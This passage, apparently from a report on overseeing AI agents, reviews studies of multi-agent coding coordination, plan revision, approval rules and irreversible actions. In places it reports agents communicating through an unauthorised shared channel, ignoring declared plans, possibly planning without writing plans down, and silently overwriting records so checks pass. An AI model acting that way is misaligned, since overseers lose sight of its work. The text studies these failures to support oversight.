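*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often pairs of agents produce changes that work together. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task has two new features that are compatible but may need changes to the same code. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, but even the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77% of tasks.

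Each agent received one feature and its own copy of the code. It could not see the other agent's work, but could send it messages at any time. A program then merged the two sets of changes, with a small model to clear up trivial conflicts, and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent did both features. These are the success rates that follow from the paper's counts:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Drop in points | Relative drop |
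|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed 25% of the time in pairs, around 50% less often than one agent. The 50% is a relative drop, rounded up from 42% and 45%, and amounts to about 20 percentage points. Their abstract gives an average drop of 30% across all models, which doesn't match the counts as either a relative drop or a difference in percentage points, since total successes fell by 46%, or about 15 points.

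Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages hardly changed the outcome. With a plain merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%, but when the program also repaired simple conflicts, the rate was 28% with or without messages. The agents had mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines, and an automatic merge can often resolve overlapping edits without that agreement.

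In one task, both agents had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, about line numbers and the order of edits. One agent intended its option to be off by default, but the other reported it as on, and neither noticed the difference. Khatua and colleagues think a single message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure.

Some merges also failed without reporting any conflicts. In another task, one agent added functions to a file while the other rewrote a class in the same place, and the new functions were missing from the merged file.

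In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each added agent also added a feature, as in the main experiment, the extra work may explain part of the drop.

CooperBench uses features selected because they were likely to conflict, and nobody planned how to divide the work. It therefore shows how badly parallel work can go when agents share code without a plan. An orchestrator that has read the whole task should be able to do better.

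### Changing the order, visibility and messages

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested that possibility along with several others. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests for changes to real software. In 85 pairs, the requests conflict because each needs a different change to the same code. Combining two separate solutions fails, although a joint solution exists. In the other 70, the requests must share an interface, the names and data formats through which two pieces of code communicate. A mismatch occurs if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

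The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 colliding pairs and 35 with a shared interface. They ran three open-weight models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, on all 155 pairs, using each model in two agent programs. A run succeeded only if the final code met both requests. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways of merging their code and counted the run as a success if any merged version passed the tests.

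| Arrangement | Opus, colliding | Opus, shared interface | Open models, colliding | Open models, shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One agent reads both and delegates each to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents, four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
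| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, with messages and the other agent's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Working in turn recovered most of what the agents had lost by working in parallel, and used about the same number of tokens. The second agent could see the first one's code and build on it. Giving each agent another turn used many more tokens without clearly improving the results.

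Reversing the order of the agents also lowered the open models' success on colliding requests from 60% to 46%. With the original order, letting the second agent read the history of edits as well as the current files lowered their success on these requests from 60% to 53%. Across the sequential runs, access to the history raised the share of handovers in which the second agent overwrote the first one's work from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request.

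Telling an agent that someone else was working on the code made little difference. Messages helped somewhat, but agents mostly checked them at the beginning and end of a turn. About a third of Opus's messages went unread, and the other agent read fewer than a quarter before its first edit. In 59% of conversations about colliding requests, the agents agreed on specific names or on who would edit what. Even then, they sometimes failed because each left the merging to the other, or because one changed the style of the code and caused a new conflict.

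Giving parallel agents the text of both requests helped much more. Opus succeeded on 56% of colliding pairs, although it used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent. In 85% of these conversations, the agents decided who owned the disputed code, and those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Sometimes one agent did everything and the other withdrew.

Of these arrangements, the delegating agent is the closest to an orchestrator with subagents. With Opus, it did only slightly worse than one agent doing everything, succeeding on two fewer colliding pairs and three fewer pairs with a shared interface. With the open models, it scored around 13 points lower on both kinds of pair. A planner that has seen all the requests can avoid much of the damage, but how much depends on the planner.

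The most important result for oversight comes from runs in which the agents could use the tests. A single Opus agent with the tests for both requests succeeded on 98% of colliding pairs, while two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded together on only 38%. So when subtasks change the same code, passing a separate test for each one is weak evidence that the combined result works.

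Mediratta and colleagues selected requests that would require coordination, so their figures don't indicate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work.

### Warnings and schedules

An orchestrator can try to prevent conflicts before work begins, or watch for them and warn the agents. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares these approaches with no coordination. Its benchmark, NP-Bench, uses Git to merge the agents' changes and then tests the result.

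In the main experiment, a producer agent renames a field on an invoice from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. At the same time, a consumer agent writes code that adds up invoices. They edit different files, so Git merges their changes without a conflict, but the total is wrong unless the consumer uses the new field. This is almost the same mistake as the renamed column in the migration task.

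The consumer was told only that a teammate might be editing a file when the system relied on reactive warnings. With advance scheduling, it received the exact new format before it started, and Git merged the producer's work first.

| Model | Runs per condition | No coordination | Reactive warning | Advance schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
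| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The schedule also worked when one producer had two, four or eight consumers, with three runs at each size. In a separate test, all five agents kept to their assigned files.

The live comparison is better evidence about the effect of information than of timing, because the scheduled consumer knew the new field's name and unit, while the warned consumer knew only that something might change. Muku made the warnings vague because he thinks real ones are vague, and he acknowledges that he did not test a late but detailed warning. Such a warning might have worked, especially if the consumer had time to revise its code.

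He also ran nine scripted scenarios without live agents. Without coordination, only one succeeded, a control in which the tasks were unrelated. Four succeeded with warnings and all nine with the schedule. Warnings helped when changes happened one after another but came too late when they happened at once. The simulation assumed that every agent followed the planner's instructions, so the perfect score mainly shows that the planner's logic works. Muku also built the planner himself and listed by hand which files each task would change, which someone or something has to predict in real work.

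### Separate copies and a merge

Most software teams that run several agents give each its own copy of the code and merge the copies afterwards. This stops agents from interfering with each other while they work, and the overseer can read each agent's changes separately. However, conflicts between the changes don't show up until the merge.

Git reports a conflict when both agents change the same lines. The renamed column and the query that uses it are in different places, so Git reports none. In 53% of ParallACT's failures with a shared interface, the changes merged cleanly but then broke because the two halves used different names or data formats. A model can resolve more conflicts than Git. With the open models, using a model to merge raised success for unaware parallel agents on colliding requests from 9% to 19%, still far below the 60% for agents working in turn.

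Some choices can't be merged. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for agents that share written state, gives an example in which one agent chooses PostgreSQL as the database and another chooses DynamoDB, so no combined text preserves both decisions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that agents can have incompatible plans, outdated memories or different permissions even when their files agree. It recommends checking the work again after a merge.

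Live systems are harder still because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, nobody can fork a production database or a running cluster and merge the copies later. In the migration task, a subagent can test on a copy of the new database, but that copy soon falls behind the real one, and emailing customers can't be practiced on a copy.

Separation may also fail without anyone noticing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised shared channel. An overseer who relies on separation should therefore check for files, services and accounts that more than one agent can reach.

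### Locks and notices of change

Locks prevent conflicts while agents work. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes, and holds them until it finishes. Databases use this method because their jobs usually take milliseconds. An agent may hold a lock for minutes or hours, and it often reads far more than it needs, so it blocks others from changing things that are irrelevant to its task. Two agents can also deadlock, with each waiting for something the other has locked.

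The alternative is to let agents work and check for conflicts later. In the usual version, called optimistic concurrency control, an agent that has read out-of-date data loses its work and starts again. Redoing the work takes much more time and compute for an agent than for a database query.

Lyu and colleagues tested locks and restarting after a conflict on ten pairs of office and cluster tasks they had designed to conflict, running each pair ten times. Without coordination, the result matched an acceptable order in only 13% of runs. Locks led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run and were barely faster than running the agents one at a time. Restarting was slower than running them one at a time and used 83% more tokens.

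Their own system fixes an order for the agents at the start but lets them all begin immediately. If an earlier agent in the order changes something that a later one has read, the later agent gets a notice and decides what to repair. In the cluster example, agent B would learn that its service had a new version and update the test copy. If a change arrives out of order, the system undoes the later changes and reapplies them in the right sequence.

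Notices alone would not be enough, because agents could keep reacting to each other. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each repairs its result whenever the other changes, they keep halving the values forever. If they act in a fixed order, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and they stop.

This system was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, used 15% more tokens, and got 95 of 100 runs right. In the other five, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. That judgment also needs oversight, and an overseer can look up the notices an agent dismissed because they go into its context.

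Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, let several agents edit the same code but reject an agent's edit if any file it has read has since changed. The agent then gets the current version of the file and a list of any others that have changed, and can try again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method passed an average of 82.5% of tests per code library, compared with 63.8% when agents worked on separate copies of the code and 66.4% for one agent. The group could take many more steps in total than the single agent, so that comparison is uneven. With two other models, the method still beat separate copies on this measure but did slightly worse than one agent.

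Its lead over separate copies was largest, 71% to 36%, on the libraries with the most dependencies between files. The researchers measured those dependencies partly from the edits they had rejected, so the grouping is rough. But it makes sense that early conflict detection helps most where conflicts are common.

Locks, notices and rejected edits all depend on knowing what an agent has read. A single shell command can read hundreds of files without listing them. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which tries to use agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they read, missed 74% of reads in a test on software tasks. Their own system avoids this problem by replacing the shell with tools that declare everything they read and write, but a person or another agent has to build those tools. Before an agent takes an action that no tool can reverse, such as sending email, the system makes it wait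 until all the earlier agents have finished.

### Agreed interfaces

Agents can work on connected parts at the same time if they first agree on how those parts connect. For the billing code, they would agree on each column's exact name, type, unit and time zone. The NP-Bench planner succeeded largely by supplying this kind of information.

The agreement has to be specific enough for a program to check. If an agent says only "I'm adding the renewal date", the name and the time zone could still be wrong. A line of the database layout specifies both, and a test can compare it with the query. One agent or the orchestrator should own the agreement, so that nobody changes it without telling the others. The CooperBench agents often relied on each other's reports because they couldn't see each other's code. With a test that both could run, they would rely on those reports much less.

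An interface can cover only the connections that someone has foreseen, and it needs to specify what the data means as well as its format. In the migration task, the orchestrator might set every column's name and type before work begins without knowing that some customers have two accounts. If the database subagent later merges those accounts to avoid duplicates, the columns still match the interface, but the billing code can no longer bill each account separately.

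### Scheduling dependent subtasks

If one subtask needs another's result, running them in order is often the simplest solution. Muku's planner schedules subtasks using a list of the files each one will change and a list of the interfaces it relies on.

1. It draws an arrow from each subtask that changes an interface to every subtask that relies on it.
2. It puts the subtasks in an order that follows the arrows. If they form a loop, it drops an arrow to break it.
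3. It groups subtasks that change different files into batches that can run at once.
4. It tells each agent which files it may change and, where relevant, which new interface to expect.

In batches chosen this way, one subtask may still need to read what another writes. The planner then relies on the agreed interface, which works only if the subtask that writes delivers what the plan specified. Running that subtask first and checking its work removes the need to assume this, but takes longer.

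The lists are hard to write in advance. Liu and colleagues found that 91% of the subtasks their manager assigned to four agents named a single file, yet half of them showed signs of depending on other subtasks. Assigning subtasks narrowly can make them look more independent than they are.

Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns becomes impractical when hundreds of developers send agents into the same code. This is less of a problem for an orchestrator with a handful of subtasks. The pause between turns also gives the overseer time to run a check and act on the result before the environment changes again.

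### One writer and many readers

An orchestrator can also follow Yan's advice and let one agent make all the changes while the others only read. As Lyu and colleagues note, every conflict in their scheme begins with a write, so an agent that only reads can't disrupt anyone else's work. The overseer then has a single sequence of changes to follow.

The writer's changes can make a reader's report out of date. This happens if a reader lists every place in the code that uses `renewal` and the writer then adds another. Each reader should therefore record which version of the code it read, and the writer should confirm any fact that a change depends on just before making the change. The arrangement also loses most of the speed that parallel writing might have offered, and the writer's context still fills up.

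Liu and colleagues use a less strict version in which several agents can edit but only a manager can commit changes to the permanent record. This gives an overseer one place to inspect the agents' work, but their edits can still conflict before the manager sees them.

One writer is the best default for most of the migration task. Other subagents can search the old database for oddities, find code that uses each column, and review proposed changes. The eight copying batches are an exception, because they meet the test for independence and can run at the same time. The database layout should be settled before work on the billing code starts. If someone has to rename a column later, the same writer should update the query, and the overseer should run the invoice comparison again.

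## Fixing the plan in advance or revising it on the way

Before the migration task begins, an orchestrator can write a sensible plan for it: settle the layout of the new database, copy the records in eight batches, update the billing code, email the customers, and delete the old database. But nobody knows yet that "status" has two meanings or that some customers have two accounts. When the agent finds out, it can treat the plan in several ways:

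- Keep to it, carrying out the steps as written.
- Replan on failure, changing the remaining steps when one of them doesn't work.
- Replan after every step, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- Start with large subtasks, and split one only when it proves too hard to do whole.

A fixed plan is easier to oversee because the overseer can approve it once and then check the work against it. If the agent keeps replanning, the plan it follows at step 150 may have little in common with the one the overseer read. The overseer needs to know how much worse the agent performs with a fixed plan, and which changes to a plan matter.

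### Splitting a subtask only when it fails

The idea of splitting only where necessary comes from *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023). ADaPT uses one language model as an executor, which acts in the environment, and another as a planner, which only writes plans. It handles a task as follows:

1. The executor attempts the whole task, then reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it reports success, ADaPT stops.
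3. If it reports failure, the planner splits the task into a few steps and states how they combine. Either every step has to succeed, or one is enough, as when a missing object could be in the drawer or on the shelf.
4. ADaPT treats each step as a task of its own and starts again from line 1, down to a maximum depth.

ADaPT doesn't split a task that the executor can do in one go, so a better executor leads to less splitting. With GPT-3.5, now a very old model, ADaPT's success rates were up to 28 percentage points higher than those of other methods in a text game about household chores, 27 points higher in a simulated online shop, and 33 points higher in a crafting game.

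The executor judges its own success, so if it wrongly reports that it has finished, ADaPT never splits the task. Failed attempts can also leave changes behind. An agent that stops partway through a batch of 5,000 records may already have copied 3,000 of them, and the new subtasks would start from that half-finished state. Before splitting a failed subtask, the agent should restore the earlier state or at least list what the attempt changed.

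Later systems can split a task before anything fails. In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an agent can split its subgoal whenever it decides to. Sun and colleagues' folding agent makes a similar choice each time it opens a branch, although mainly to save context.

Some evidence supports waiting before splitting subgoals further. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans by people and by models for 104 tasks on live websites. About 70% of the models' splits let the agent achieve a subgoal it had previously failed, but splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder.

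### Fixed plans against revised ones

Replanning beat a fixed plan most clearly in a test with a simulated robot arm. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) had the arm prepare dumplings. One step, aligning the wrapper, failed at random 30% of the time. With a fixed plan, the robot finished in 70 of 100 trials. When its planner ran again after each step, it finished in all 100 and needed only 0.7 more steps on average.

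The fixed plan allowed no second attempt, so 70% is the chance that the alignment works the first time. The planner was also a set of rules, not a language model. Given the current state, it listed the remaining steps, so after a failed alignment it listed the alignment again, which is closer to retrying than to changing the plan. In a later test on three tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the plan fixed but allowed retries and recovery actions, such as resetting the wrapper. This version averaged 94.3%, compared with 100% for the full system, so most of the benefit didn't require replanning.

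The results differ for web agents. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and revised plans on 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites in a sandbox. An agent with no planning step had failed each of these tasks in all 25 attempts. In the fixed version, one model call wrote a plan from the goal and a picture of the first page, and a separate agent then followed it. In the other version, a single agent wrote a new plan at every step. Each version attempted every task five times.

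| Model | Plan | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs on those tasks | Successful runs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | New at every step | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed list | 5.1% | 42% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed, in prose | 5.1% | 75% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | New at every step | 5.1% | 55% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Fixed list | 2.5% | 85% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Fixed, in prose | 3.8% | 63% | 2.4% |
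| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New at every step | 9.5% | 39% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed list | 5.7% | 53% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed, in prose | 7.6% | 73% | 5.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Over all runs, a fixed list did no better than replanning with any of the three models, although a fixed plan in prose did better with two of them. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that fixed plans are more consistent, and most of their comparisons support this. But consistency counts only the tasks an agent solved at least once, so an agent that solves just the easiest ones will look consistent. Qwen's 85%, for example, is based on four tasks.

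The replanning agents often looped, lost track of their progress, or marked parts of the task as finished too early. It isn't clear that replanning caused this, because these agents also had to plan and act in the same call, while the fixed-plan version kept the two separate.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, made a cleaner comparison. They ran three open-weight models on four benchmarks, with the same tools for every kind of plan. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, in that order:

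| Benchmark | Fixed plan | Revised after each step | Split into subgoals at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | 56 / 55 / 52% | 63 / 66 / 55% | 84 / 71 / 60% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5 / 4 / 15% | 5 / 3 / 11% | 4 / 3 / 8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 37 / 30 / 25% | 40 / 24 / 17% | 44 / 33 / 29% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 37 / 36 / 29% | 39 / 32 / 36% | 54 / 40 / 38% |

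Replanning helped all three models in the household game. On every other benchmark, DeepSeek did slightly better with replanning and Qwen did worse. On every benchmark except Mind2Web, the best of these three kinds of plan for every model was to have an orchestrator split the task into subgoals at the start and give them to separate workers. How the agent organises the work therefore seems to matter more than whether it revises the plan after each step. In a fourth arrangement, the agent carried out several different plans and a judge picked the best result. This beat the other three for DeepSeek and Qwen on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, but it also gave the agent several attempts at each task.

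Aghzal and colleagues tested an agent that could replan after failing. The agent attempted each subgoal in turn, and a model checked whether it had succeeded. After repeated failures, the agent could rewrite the plan once, either keeping what had worked or starting over. The rewritten plans were less similar to human plans. The share of steps in the human plans that had an exact counterpart in the agent's fell from 61% to 56% for plans in plain English, and from 68% to 59% for plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies each action's preconditions and effects. Even so, the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning.

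An agent that has explored a website knows things that neither it nor a person could have put in a plan written from the home page. Part of the drop may also come from the counting method. An agent that kept its old plan had to list only the remaining steps, so finished steps could count as missing. This might explain why missing steps rose from 2% to 15% in the PDDL plans.

The agent succeeded on just 36% of tasks even with a plan made by people, which limits how much better planning could help. It often clicked on the wrong thing or repeated an action that had no effect. The check that triggered replanning was also unreliable. The researchers agreed with 41 of the 50 results they reviewed, so the agent would sometimes have replanned when nothing was wrong or carried on after a failure.

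The results differ largely because the agents fail in different ways. A robot whose grip slips needs to try again, whereas a web agent that planned to use a menu that doesn't exist needs a different plan. An agent whose plan is working has little to gain from replanning and might lose track of which step it is on.

### Training an agent to choose when to replan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let V be the reward an agent can expect from its current situation if it follows a given plan. The agent should replan only if

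E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Replanning requires the agent to write more text, takes time, and causes instability when the agent changes course. The instability is modeled as k · f · (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent replans, and Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequent replanning therefore adds little instability if the plans are good. The agent never calculates any of this, but the formula predicts that replanning sometimes works better than replanning never or always.

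In one set of tests, Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a game like a simple Minecraft, and searched for a target in a graph that it could see only in part. It did best in both when it replanned every few steps. In the graph search, the version that planned at every step backtracked the most. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually ended up planning either always or never.

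Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the choice. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every two to twelve steps. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding progress in the game and subtracting a penalty for the length of each plan. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained 70B model's 0.379, and produced 85% less text. Without the imitation step, reinforcement learning gave worse results when the model could plan than when it couldn't.

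The trained agent also followed plans that people wrote. With these plans it collected diamonds, the hardest goal in Crafter, which it never managed alone. An agent trained only by imitation followed such plans less reliably. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that an agent can learn to plan for itself and still accept someone else's plan.

But the same training can leave an overseer with less to read. When the researchers raised the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer plans without playing much worse. They suspect it had begun to plan without writing anything down. The reward also did not encourage the agent to report a change of plan. Anyone who trains an agent this way and wants to approve its plans should exempt those plans from the penalty.

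### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Approving a fixed plan achieves little if the agent doesn't follow it. Oota and colleagues measured how often this happens by having an agent write a plan, leaving the plan in its context, and letting it work as usual. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

In the household game, 22–27% of runs passed, compared with 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on software faults and 42–68% on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household game, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. The plan for the migration task has at least a dozen steps if each batch counts as one.

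The measure is strict, since one skipped step counts as a failure even if the step turned out to be unnecessary. It is also rough. Two people who checked 100 of the runs agreed only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as well. An overseer reading a trajectory would probably find it just as hard to tell whether the agent kept to its plan.

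A program can enforce the order of steps by holding the plan and giving the agent one step at a time. Oota and colleagues tested this with fixed plans. In ten of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, these agents succeeded at least as often as agents that only had a plan in their context. The comparison is loose because the second group could also choose other kinds of plan, but it does not suggest that enforcement generally hurts performance.

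Enforcement ensures that the agent receives each step, but not that it completes the step. In the household game, agents with an enforced fixed plan completed every step in 54–73% of tasks. Agents that revised the plan after each step completed the whole plan in every task, but this is a weaker result than it sounds, because an agent that can rewrite its remaining steps can always end up having followed its latest plan.

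Reading a plan also gave little indication of whether it would work. In the same game, a model rated each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the task. The correlation between this rating and success was at most 0.18 for every kind of plan. The average rating for most kinds was between 2.4 and 2.8, so the ratings may have varied too little to show a strong link. Still, the overseer should approve a plan mainly for the limits it sets, and rely on later checks to show whether it worked.

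### Which changes need new approval

If every change to the plan needs approval, an agent that replans after each step will send about 200 requests during the migration task, and the overseer will soon stop reading them. But the first approval means very little if the agent can then change anything without asking. A workable rule has to let the agent change how it does the work, but not whatever the overseer relied on when approving the plan.

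To make that possible, the approved plan should state five things besides its steps:

- G, the result the task must achieve, including anything that must stay the same.
- W, the files, tables and accounts the agent may change.
- K, the checks the work must pass, and the actions that have to wait for them.
- I, the irreversible actions, with whom or what each one affects.
- F, the facts the plan takes for granted.

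Writing G′, W′, K′ and I′ for the revised plan, the agent can go ahead without asking if

G′ = G, W′ ⊆ W, K′ ⊇ K and I′ ⊆ I

and every fact in F that the remaining steps depend on still holds. It can retry a step, reorder independent subtasks, rewrite a script or add a check, as long as it records the change. If any condition fails, the agent stops the affected subtasks and asks. Work that doesn't depend on the answer can continue.

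Agents are most likely to overlook condition F, because a plan's steps can stay the same even when a fact that led the overseer to approve them turns out to be false. The PDDL plans suggest that asking a model to write down such conditions needn't make its plans worse. Before any replanning, 85% of their steps corresponded to something in the human plan, compared with 71% for plans in plain English.

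The agent should always compare a revision with the last plan the overseer approved, not with its own previous version. Otherwise ten small changes could add up to a different job without any of them needing approval. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan rather than drifting silently. By that standard, an agent may change its plan a great deal as long as it reports the changes.

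The rule also works with ADaPT-style splitting. When a subtask proves too hard and the agent splits it, each piece may change only what the original subtask was allowed to change, and the original check still applies to the combined result. The overseer doesn't have to approve the split.

A program can compare W, K and I between two versions of a plan and enforce W by denying the agent access to everything else. Deciding whether G has changed, or whether a fact in F still holds, takes judgment. The agent proposing to continue shouldn't make that decision alone. A second model can read the revision and the agent's recent observations, then pass doubtful cases to the overseer.

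None of the experiments above measured how many revisions an overseer would need to see under a rule like this. The number depends heavily on how well F is written. If F leaves out an important fact, it won't trigger a request when that fact turns out to be false, but listing every conceivable fact will trigger too many requests.

### Duplicate customer IDs in the migration task

Suppose the agent has copied four of the eight batches, or 20,000 records. The fifth stops with an error because the new database doesn't allow two customers to have the same ID. The approved plan relied on every ID being unique.

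The agent can investigate without asking, since reading changes nothing. It finds that 312 customers in the fifth batch share an ID with someone in the first four. The two customers who share each ID are different people. The company once bought a smaller competitor whose customer numbers overlapped with its own, and the old database used a separate "company" column to tell the two groups apart.

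The agent could respond in several ways:

| Proposed change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the batch again | No | The plan stays the same, but the error will recur |
| Copy the other 4,688 records and hold back the 312 | No | These records are needed whatever the overseer decides, and the 312 stay on the list |
| Leave the 312 out for good | Yes | The result no longer includes every customer (G) |
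| Give the 312 new IDs | Yes | Customers' numbers change (G), and the comparison with the old records needs an exception (K) |
| Identify customers by company and ID together | Yes | The layout and billing code relied on the ID being unique (F) |
| Overwrite the existing record when two IDs clash | Yes | It destroys the new copies of 312 other customers' records (G) |

Overwriting is the most dangerous option because it looks like a minor bug fix. The agent would only have to change a few words in the script so that it inserts or updates each record instead of just inserting it. The fifth batch would then finish without an error and pass its own check, since all 5,000 of its records would be there and match the originals. The missing customers would be from the first four batches, which had already passed their checks. Only a new count of the whole database would reveal that 312 records had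 gone.

The agent should therefore copy the 4,688 unaffected records, pause anything that looks up a customer by ID alone, and send the overseer one request. The request should state which fact turned out to be false, how many customers it affects, what the agent has already done, and what each option would change. New IDs would be simpler for the billing code, but 312 people would see an unfamiliar customer number on their next invoice. Identifying customers by company and ID together would avoid this but require changes to the database layout and every query that looks up a customer. The overseer may know which option the business would prefer, and the agent can't learn this from the database.

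Suppose the overseer chooses to use the company and ID together. The approved plan now depends on this combination being unique, which the agent can confirm with one query before it continues. It then adds the company column to the 24,688 records it has copied, copies the 312 it held back, and repeats the checks on all five batches. It doesn't need to ask again before updating the billing queries or adding a test with two customers who share an ID, because those changes stay within the new plan. But the overseer does need to review the approval for the emails, because if the mailing script finds each address by ID alone, it could send one customer's account details to another.

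## Actions that cannot be undone

If the mailing script sends one customer's account details to another, a later check can find the mistake, but nobody can take the message back. Most ways of making agents reliable depend on being able to try again. An agent can retry a failed test because the failure did no harm, and a model has to make mistakes before it can learn from them. An overseer can compare the outcomes of several attempts only if it can discard the ones it rejects, although agents can still vote on an action before one of them takes it.

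*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent abandon a failing approach. The agent gives a reason and returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always roll back an agent's history h by cutting off the end, but whether it can restore the environment e depends on what the agent did.

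The timing of a check therefore matters as much as its quality. With the error rate and 90% check from the earlier comparison of block sizes, a 20-step block that prepares the customer emails leads to a faulty mailing about 2% of the time if the check runs before sending, and 18% of the time if it runs afterwards.

### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) distinguishes settings where mistakes are tolerable from the rest. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano called the other part of the problem "handling catastrophes", and a later note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, calls it the high-stakes setting.

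Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions it makes before retraining can take the latest data into account. The goal in a low-stakes setting is to do almost as well as a system that always behaves well, with a total shortfall of at most

O(ρ · k · √T)

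The shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. But the bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If it is, developers don't have to anticipate every unusual situation, because if the system behaves badly in a new one, retraining corrects this before much harm is done. The mathematical guarantee covers only simple (convex) training problems, but Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

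For agents, k can be very large. A thousand copies of a model that each take 200 steps a day make six million decisions in a month. The later note suggests one to three months between rounds of retraining, but an agent could email all 40,000 of a company's customers within minutes. Developers have more control over ρ, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't lose the company's records in one step.

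Fixing code in a private copy, searching documents and drafting a report are usually low-stakes. Paying suppliers, emailing every customer, publishing private data and changing a system that people rely on are often high-stakes. The migration task is mostly low-stakes but has two high-stakes steps.

An action's stakes don't depend only on whether it can be reversed. Nobody can unsend an email with a typo, but it does little harm, while an hour without patient records could be disastrous for a hospital even if the records come back intact. A low-stakes setting can also go badly wrong. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. An agent's reversible mistakes can accumulate in the same way if nobody notices in time to reverse them.

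### Three classes of action

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely reversible | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a file after saving a copy | A colleague edits the file too |
| Reversible at a cost | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known price | Booking a hotel room | The cancellation deadline passes |
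| Irreversible | Nothing restores or makes up for the earlier state | Deleting the only copy of a database | Someone makes a backup first |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, adding one for actions with no effect and one for actions that only a person or an outside process can repair. They count an action as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a database meets these conditions if the agent can restore a private backup. If only an administrator can restore it, recovery takes more time and effort. In the migration task, the backups disappear with the database, so the deletion is irreversible.

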